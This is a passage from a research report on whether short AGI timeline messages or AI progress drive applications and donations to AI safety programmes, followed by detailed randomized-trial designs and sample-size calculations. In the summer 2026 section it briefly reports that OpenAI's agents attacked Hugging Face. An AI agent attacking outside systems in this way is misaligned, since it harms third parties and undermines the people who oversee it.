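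Some of the change in forecasts came from corrections to forecasting methods rather than from AI progress. AI Futures Project had not fully accounted for AI research getting harder as easy discoveries run out, and including this lengthened its forecasts by one or two years. Lifland also moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the team had corrected its forecasting model. If news of such a correction had reached donors or applicants on a known date, before other news, their response could have helped show whether messaging affects donations and career choices independently of AI progress.

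Journalists publicised the forecasts that AGI would arrive later while MATS was accepting applications for summer 2026. On 6 January, twelve days before the deadline, The Guardian published *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026), and the Irish Examiner reprinted it. In the same weeks, programmers and others were discovering how much Claude Code could do. AI capabilities seemed more impressive than ever while a well-known forecaster was telling people to expect AGI later.

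The three readings lead to different expectations for that round:

- If progress did it, applications should have kept rising, perhaps especially once people had tried Claude Code.
- If messaging did it, growth should have slowed as forecasts lengthened.
- If messages carried the progress, applications should have risen if advocates kept explaining the latest models, and slowed if they lost interest or credibility.

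MATS recorded 2,210 applications, its highest total to that date, and recorded growth was faster than for summer 2025, when the mood was more urgent. At face value, both facts favour AI progress over messaging as the explanation. However, MATS may have counted the two years' applications differently, and it had made the form easier, which could have hidden a slight fall in interest.

The messages hadn't disappeared either. Someone who watched 80,000 Hours' video about *AI 2027* in August might have waited until January to apply. Many of the later forecasts still counted as short timelines. 80,000 Hours called even ten years an uncomfortably short time to prepare, and the Guardian's headline about a delay still mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. Someone who had never heard of *AI 2027* might have found that story more alarming than reassuring.

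The appeal of MATS's own advertising for the round was less likely to depend on when people expected AGI. In its announcement, MATS called reducing AI risk one of the world's most urgent problems, but gave no date for AGI. It put more emphasis on its $15,000 stipend, its mentors and its alumni's jobs.

Several more rounds would provide a better test than this one. 80,000 Hours thinks the mood about AI swings more than AI capabilities do, from urgency in early 2025 to calm that autumn and back to urgency in February 2026. Applications should therefore grow fairly smoothly if they follow capabilities, but rise and fall if they follow the mood. MATS has had several deadlines since early 2025, but it would need to publish totals for the most recent rounds and correct for changes to its form, pay and subjects. Even then, most programmes would have only five or six observations.

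### Why summer 2026 is harder still

News, warnings and appeals came close together from July to September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the incident that Engagious later described to its focus groups. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in September. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and cooperation on how fast to develop AI.

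It is hard even to classify these events as messages or AI progress. The attack was news about what AI agents could do, but people also cited it as a warning. A pause in training is a company's decision about its own models, though a reader could reasonably take it as a sign that the company was frightened. Amodei's essay proposed actions for companies and governments, but a graduate could also have read it and applied for a job in AI safety. She would then have been responding to the essay, to the attacks that made it seem urgent, and perhaps to Anthropic's reputation for building powerful AI.

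MATS closed applications for autumn 2026 on 7 June, before the attack, and for winter 2027 on 6 September, after it. For the winter round, MATS had also raised its stipend and was featuring tracks in biosecurity and founding new organisations, which were not options in the summer 2026 form. If applications increased between the two rounds, the cause could have been the attack, the August pause, the higher pay or the new tracks. It can't have been Amodei's essay, which came out six days after the winter deadline.

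### Looking for a comparison group

Researchers could try to remove the effect of AI progress by comparing people who saw short-timeline messages with people who saw the same AI news but not the messages. A difference-in-differences study would subtract the change in the second group's donations or career choices from the change in the first group's. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the messages.

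The general public is the most obvious comparison group, but it has become less suitable. In 2023, most Americans heard about ChatGPT, but few read appeals to work on AI safety. By 2025, *AI 2027* had reached large podcasts and newspapers, so many people outside the field had seen a short-timeline message. The public also follows AI less closely than people in the field. Someone who once saw Claude Code mentioned on television has learned less about AI progress than a programmer who uses it every day.

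There is also no equivalent of applying to MATS for the general public. Polls measure opinions, and some hardly move even when people are worried. In April 2025, AI Futures Project noted that only 1% of Americans had named climate change as the country's most important problem in the latest Gallup poll. The team expected only 4% to name AI in 2027, even in its own dramatic scenario. Little change in that poll would therefore be poor evidence that AI news had not affected people.

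Researchers could use applications to animal welfare or global health programmes to help control for circumstances that these causes share with AI safety, such as FTX's collapse and changes in the size of the effective altruism movement. But short-timeline messages may draw people away from these causes. Suppose a message adds 80 applicants to AI safety, 20 of whom would otherwise have applied to an animal welfare fellowship. A difference-in-differences study would add the 20 applicants animal welfare lost to the 80 AI safety gained and report an effect of 100. The comparison also can't separate the effect of messages from that of AI progress, because a better AI model gives people a reason to work on AI safety but not a similar reason to work on farm animals.

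Comparing AI safety fellowships with fellowships outside AI would help account for other causes of rising applications, but it also couldn't separate the effect of short-timeline messages from that of AI progress. Chatbots make it easier to apply for a biology or public policy fellowship, and a shortage of entry-level jobs may make those programmes more attractive too. If applications to MATS rose by 80% and applications to similar fellowships outside AI rose by 20%, general conditions might explain about 20 of the 80 percentage points. The remaining 60 would still include both effects.

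Programmes for people who want to build AI, without a focus on safety, would be a closer match. Applicants to machine learning residencies and doctorates see the same models as MATS applicants and often have the same skills. If those programmes grew by 50% while MATS grew by 80%, the 30-point difference would be a better starting point for estimating how much safety messages added to MATS's growth. But a frightening incident might draw people towards safety research and away from building AI, which would make the messages look more effective than they were. A short-timeline message could also persuade someone to join an AI company before it was too late, which would hide part of the message's effect.

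Researchers would normally check whether two programmes had grown at similar rates before the messages and news began. They can't do that for MATS, because it first ran at full scale in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

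## Experiments that could separate the two causes

An organisation with a mailing list or waiting list can randomly choose who receives a short-timeline message, while everyone still sees the same AI news. This creates a better comparison group than any in the historical record. Economists and charities have run similar trials on other subjects, and their results show how large the groups must be and what tends to go wrong.

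### Four versions of one email

A charity could start with its next fundraising email:

1. It divides its mailing list at random into four equal groups, keeping members of the same household together.
2. Everyone receives the same subject line and the same request for money. One group also reads a forecast date for AGI, one reads a recent capability result, such as a new test score, and one reads both. Neutral text about the charity's work keeps the four emails equally long.
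3. The charity records who gives within a month, how much they give, and who unsubscribes.

Suppose that these shares of each group give (the numbers are invented):

| | No forecast date | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| No capability result | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Capability result | 2.3% | 2.9% |

A regression with an interaction term describes all four groups at once:

Gift = *a* + *b* × Date + *c* × Result + *d* × (Date × Result) + error

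Gift is 1 if the person gave and 0 if they didn't. Date and Result are each 1 if the person's email contained the paragraph of that name and 0 if it didn't.

- *a* is the response to the plain email, 2.0%.
- *b* is the effect of adding the date to the plain email, 0.2 percentage points.
- *c* is the effect of adding the capability result to the plain email, 0.3 points.
- *d* is the interaction, 0.4 points. It is the extra response when people read both paragraphs, beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

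For people who also read the capability result, the date raises the response by *b* + *d*, or 0.6 points. A positive *d* would support the idea that messages and AI progress reinforce each other. If *d* were negative, the effects of the two paragraphs would partly overlap.

The charity must compare everyone it emailed, not just those who opened the email or clicked a link. The emails must also differ only in the forecast date. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, wrote to 50,083 past donors to an American civil liberties group and offered two thirds of them a matching grant. Of those offered the match, 2.2% gave within a month, compared with 1.8% of the others. But the reply card with the offer was headed "Now is the time to give!" and warned about losing the fight, while the other card had a large logo in that space. The extra gifts could have come from the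 match, the urgent wording or both. An email that combined a 2028 forecast with a plea to give today would have the same problem.

A more basic limitation is that *c* measures only the effect of hearing about one more test result, not the effect of AI progress, because people whose email leaves out the score have still used chatbots and read the news. The charity could get closer by repeating the trial through the year and comparing the date's effect in the weeks after a major AI release with its effect in quiet weeks. It would still choose at random who reads the date, but the news would be real. It would need many releases, because any one might coincide with Christmas or a stock market crash.

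### Two honest forecasts

A charity that expects AGI around 2035 can choose at random which real forecast its donors read, and name the forecaster, but it can't honestly tell half of them to expect AGI in 2027. Roth and Wohlfart (2019) used this method in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, with 1,124 Americans in full-time work. Each participant read one of two genuine estimates, from different professional forecasters, of the chance that the economy would shrink in a coming quarter. Some read an estimate of 35%, and the rest read one of 5%.

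People moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the one they read. Those who read the gloomier forecast became more worried about losing their jobs and planned to spend less. People also reported changing their shareholdings. Roth and Wohlfart reached 65% of the participants again two weeks later, and among them the differences in expectations had shrunk but mostly remained.

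For AGI, one group could read a 2028 forecast from the AI Futures Project. When *AI 2027* came out, this was Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts. He has since changed it, so the email would have to date the forecast or use his latest one. The other group could read the expert panel's median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, where AGI means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

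If donors also moved a third of the way, the two groups' own forecasts would end up about seven years apart (22 ÷ 3). The charity could then divide the difference in giving by seven to estimate the effect of believing that AGI will come a year sooner. This only works if the date affects giving solely by changing when people expect AGI, and not, for example, by making AI seem more dangerous or the charity less trustworthy. The charity should also check that beliefs moved, using a separate random sample of its donors because a questionnaire about AGI could itself affect giving. Donors may ignore a date they don't believe, which is one possible reason why earlier dates generally didn't raise concern about job loss in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

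The 2028 and 2050 forecasts also come from different people and use different definitions, and one depends on a condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts' forecasts change substantially with the wording of the question. Forecasts from two members of one panel who answered the same question would be better to compare, and may be easy to find. In a 2025 survey that the review cites, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

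Even if both emails are true, a donor who reads only the earliest forecast can get a misleading impression of expert opinion and might draw down her savings because of it. The charity could add a line to both emails saying that experts disagree by decades, but this would probably shrink the effect it wants to measure. It could also send everyone both forecasts afterwards, which would be fairer, but the charity could then no longer compare the groups to see whether the effect lasted.

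### How many people a trial needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the two groups who act.

| Outcome | Without the message | With the message | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives after an email | 2.0% | 2.4% | 21,000 |
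| Gives after an email | 2.0% | 2.2% | 81,000 |
| Changes career after advice | 10% | 15% | 680 |
| Changes career after advice | 10% | 11% | 14,700 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting an interaction also takes more people than detecting an average effect of the same size. In the invented email results, the date raised the response by an average of 0.4 points across the two kinds of email, which the charity could detect with about 45,000 people in total. The interaction was also 0.4 points, but detecting it would take about 180,000 people, because its estimate combines the chance errors of four small groups instead of two large ones. Several charities could run the same trial and pool their results, as long as each assigned its own donors at random.

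Even very large trials can miss small effects. *Framing and Social Information Nudges at Wikipedia* (2021) describes six trials of donation banners by Wikimedia Germany, each with between 1.2 and 6.6 million banner views. The smallest changes these trials could reliably detect were between 7% and 13% of the usual donation rate. In one trial, some readers saw that 359,000 people had donated the year before, while others saw that more than 400,000 a year had donated over recent years. This is another example of varying a message using true figures.

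Career trials have far fewer participants. With 1,000 advisees per group and a 10% rate of career change, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.8 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 3.8 percentage points. A message would have to increase career changes by more than a third for the trial to detect it reliably. Detecting a one-point increase would take 80,000 Hours more than twenty years of advice calls at its 2024 rate.

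A small trial can miss a large effect even when the outcome is an easy action, such as signing a petition. Sam Nadel's proposed trial of AI risk messages had eight conditions and about 1,600 participants, so at most 200 people would have read each message. If 10% of people would sign a petition anyway, a message would have to roughly double that share for the trial to detect its effect. According to Nadel, recruiting participants would have taken $13,175 of a budget of about $52,750, so doubling the sample would have raised the budget by about a quarter.

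### Why large gifts get in the way

A change in how many people give is easier to detect than a change in how much they give. Suppose a charity emails 21,000 people and 2% of them give $100 each, for a total of $42,000. If a different message to a second group of the same size raised the response to 2.4%, it would bring in another $8,400. A single $100,000 gift in either group would be about twelve times as large as that difference. It would also increase the spread of donations so much that the charity would need more than a thousand times as many people to detect the same change in the average donation per recipient.

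Fundraising researchers limit the influence of large donors on their results. Karlan and List left out people who had ever given more than $1,000. In the German trial of Save the Children adverts, Adena and Hager capped the donations they counted from each postal code at €1,000 a day. A charity should set such a limit before it sees the results, because it might otherwise choose the one that makes its appeal look more effective.

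A trial that limits large gifts can't explain the growth in AI safety funding, because most of that growth came from a few very large donors. There are too few of these donors to divide into groups, and it would be hard to keep them from discussing the trial with each other.

### A talk about timelines

To study careers, an organisation could send random invitations to an online talk:

1. Recruit people who are considering a career change, and ask about their plans and when they expect AGI.
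2. Invite a third of them to a talk on AI safety careers that includes the case for short timelines, and a third to a talk with the same speaker and the same job advice but no dates. The rest receive no invitation.
3. Six months, one year and three years later, check what jobs everyone has, including those who never turned up.

Comparing the two talks gives the effect of adding the case for short timelines, while comparing either talk with no invitation gives the effect of the whole talk, including the job advice and any useful contacts.

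Not everyone invited to the short-timeline talk will attend. Suppose 40% do, while 5% of those not invited attend anyway. A year later, 12% of the invited group and 10% of the uninvited group have changed career. The invitation raised attendance by 35 points and career changes by 2, so the talk's effect on people who attended because they were invited is 2 ÷ 0.35, or about 5.7 points. This assumes that the invitation itself changes nobody's career. An invitation headed "AGI by 2030?" would invalidate the calculation because it is also a short-timeline message.

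The closest precedent is a pair of randomized trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work that benefits animals. It invited a random half of 134 applicants to an advice call and a random half of 321 applicants to an online course, and turned the others away. After six months, the share of people reporting a new role that could help them do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the call group than in its control group. The course seemed to change people's career plans. Neither service had much effect on attitudes, so a trial of short-timeline messaging that measured only opinions could miss an effect on jobs.

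These results are weaker than they look, because more people in the control groups failed to answer the second survey, and the groups who did answer may no longer have been comparable. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, it found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The trials were also very small. Animal Advocacy Careers later reported that about 7% of people who took its course started a new paid role in animal advocacy within six months. If the rate without the course were also 7%, the course trial could reliably have detected only a rise to about 17% or more, and the trial of calls only a rise to about 24% or more.

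Researchers can also spoil a random comparison by dropping people who didn't take in the message. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had American parents read either a climate report or an AI-written letter from 2050. They analysed only the 1,654 people who read both of the futures they were shown. That left 659 people with the report but only 480 with a letter from their own future child. If the groups began at about the same size, the parents who finished the letter may have been unusually patient or worried. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on donations, though the results are compatible with a rise of up to 9 or 10 percentage points.

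### One sentence in a job offer

Trials with Teach For America, which places graduates as teachers in American schools, show that a short message can affect a real career choice. *Can Social Information Affect What Job You Choose and Keep?* (Coffman, Featherstone and Kessler, 2017) studied thousands of people who had offers from the programme. Those who were told what share of the previous year's successful applicants had joined were more likely to accept, finish training, start teaching and return for a second year. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the message was a single sentence in the offer letter.

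A fellowship could test whether timelines affect career choices by adding one of two real AGI forecasts to its offer letters at random, then recording who accepts and who still works in AI safety two years later. This would show whether timelines affect people who have already applied, but not whether they bring in new applicants. People with an offer only have to answer it, while someone who reads a forecast in a newsletter still has to find a job, apply and be chosen.

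Whether people can act on a message may also depend on their finances. In *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019) randomly increased the grants and loans offered to nearly 7,300 potential teachers. Most didn't respond to an extra $600, but those in the worst financial position joined at higher rates. The result was the same in a third year of the experiment. BlueDot Impact could vary both the forecast in its emails and whether it offers a small grant. If the forecast affected only people offered the grant, that would mean short timelines persuade some people who can't afford to change jobs without help.

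University careers services could reach people before they commit to a career. Jiang and Zen (2023), in *Information Asymmetry in Job Search*, worked with the careers centre at the University of California, Berkeley, to show some of 1,100 final-year students what graduates from their own courses earned. They first asked the students what salaries they expected, and found that some had overestimated the salaries on offer. Asking first matters just as much with AGI forecasts, because a student who already expects AGI in 2029 has little to learn from a forecast of 2028.

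### Withholding adverts from some regions

An organisation that advertises to strangers often can't follow individuals, but it can compare places. In the German trial, Adena and Hager sorted 7,686 postal codes into blocks of six with similar donation potential. In each block, four received Facebook adverts for two weeks and two received none. The number of donations to Save the Children rose by about 12%, and each euro of advertising brought in €1.45 within about seven weeks.

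80,000 Hours could run an experiment by showing different adverts in different regions. Out of every six similar regions, two would get a video with a forecast date, two the same video without the date, and two no advert. 80,000 Hours would then count requests for advice, job applications and donations by people's home region. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the date.

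This design would underestimate the effect if people in the regions without adverts saw the video anyway, and an organisation can't stop friends from sharing it. AI safety applicants may also be too few and too geographically concentrated. If half of the San Francisco Bay Area were in the control group, people in the two halves would still talk to each other. Even if MATS's 2,210 applicants for summer 2026 had been split evenly between regions with and without adverts, chance variation would have hidden any effect smaller than about 12%.

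Page visits are more plentiful than pledges or gifts, but they don't show whether either followed. *Message Test (Feb 2022)* reports that adverts for Giving What We Can drew the most page visits per dollar when they stressed how many other people had joined.

### Changing a course one group at a time

A training organisation that wants all its students to learn about timelines can still run a trial by introducing the material to different groups at different times. BlueDot, for example, could randomly assign its course groups to get a unit on short timelines in January, May or September. All the groups would experience the same AI releases.

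Difference-in-differences then gives the unit's effect. Suppose the share of students in the January groups who applied for AI safety jobs within six months rose from 10% before the change to 14% after it, while the share in groups that hadn't yet changed rose from 9% to 11% over the same period. The effect is the 4-point rise minus the 2-point rise, or 2 percentage points. This assumes that both sets of groups would otherwise have changed equally, which is plausible if the order is random but not if the keenest tutors get the new unit first.

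If the unit's effect grows as tutors get better at teaching it, comparing later groups with those that have already changed can distort the estimate, so BlueDot should compare each set of groups only with groups that are still waiting to change. Students in a discussion group influence one another, which means the study needs a larger sample. With ten students per group and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, BlueDot would need 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many students as the usual formula for independent students gives.

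### Choosing publication dates at random

The events of spring 2025 are hard to separate in MATS's records partly because nobody chose their dates with a study in mind. An organisation could plan its next twelve appeals in advance, pick two possible weeks for each, and choose between them by coin toss. Appeal dates then couldn't follow the news, so an AI release would coincide with an appeal only by chance.

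Requests for career advice suit this design because they have no deadline. 80,000 Hours received about 180 a week in 2024. At that rate, comparing one appeal week with one ordinary week could reliably detect only an increase of at least about 29%. Comparing twelve pairs of weeks would lower that minimum to between 8% and 9%. The real minimums would be higher, because holidays and news make weekly numbers vary more than they would by chance alone.

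### Why an admission cut-off doesn't help

Fellowships often accept applicants who score above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a later difference between them is good evidence of the effect of being accepted. If 80% of those just above the cutoff work in AI safety two years later, compared with 50% of those just below, then the fellowship raised the share by about 30 percentage points.

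The 30-point gap doesn't measure the effect of messages, because everyone in the comparison had already decided to apply. It could be the same size whether a short-timeline essay had brought in all of them or none of them had read about timelines. If another trial showed that an appeal produced extra applicants, a researcher could use this comparison to estimate how many of those the fellowship turned into AI safety staff.

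### What organisations could record now

The necessary records are scattered among organisations that mostly collect them for other purposes.

| Organisation | Records it has or could readily obtain | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Requests for advice and placements through its job board | Date of first contact, stated timeline and reason for applying |
| MATS | Application forms, repeat applications and alumni jobs | Dates of started and unfinished forms, and the link each person followed |
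| BlueDot Impact | Course and grant applications | The version of the material each student read |
| Giving What We Can | Pledges and donations through its platform | Which appeals each donor received, and when she had planned to give |

The question about timelines should define AGI and ask for the year by which the person thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving. It should come before any message and use the same wording every year. The question about reasons should list a new AI model, a forecast, a friend, an adviser and the pay as separate options, in random order, with room for people to answer in their own words. Applicants may still give the answer they think the organisation wants, which *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) treats as a problem researchers should plan for. An organisation can reduce this problem by hiding the answers from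 the people who select applicants.

Some of these organisations already know how to run trials. *Pledge page (options trial)*, from EAMT, a group that tests marketing for effective altruism, describes how Giving What We Can randomly varied how it presented its pledge options to see which version produced the most pledges. It assigned versions by browser, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could have seen two versions. In a trial of AGI forecasts, assigning versions by email address would reduce that risk.

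### Gifts and moves that only came sooner

An early difference between two groups can disappear if the message only made people act sooner. In this invented example, the two messages appear equally effective after six months.

| Time since the message | No message: changed career | Message A: changed career | Message B: changed career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 year | 8% | 10% | 11% |
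| 2 years | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 4 years | 18% | 18% | 21% |

Message A made some people move sooner, but the control group had caught up by the fourth year. Message B produced a lasting increase of 3 percentage points in the share of people who moved. Since 80,000 Hours expects plan changes to take up to four years, a career trial should run for at least four years.

Researchers can follow people for that long without relying on surveys alone. *Liquidity for Teachers* (Coffman, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) combined Teach For America's records with surveys and public LinkedIn profiles to follow people for a few years. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked LinkedIn, which avoided losing data when people didn't answer. Whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know which group a person was in, because the result they hope for could affect whether they count "AI policy analyst" as safety work.

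For donations, the follow-up should include at least two of a donor's usual giving seasons and cover gifts to other charities. Many people give once a year, so an appeal in October can look successful until December, when the same donors don't give again. Karlan and List cite a trial with Zurich students in which those who received a matching offer gave less than the control group in the long run, which a one-month follow-up would have missed.
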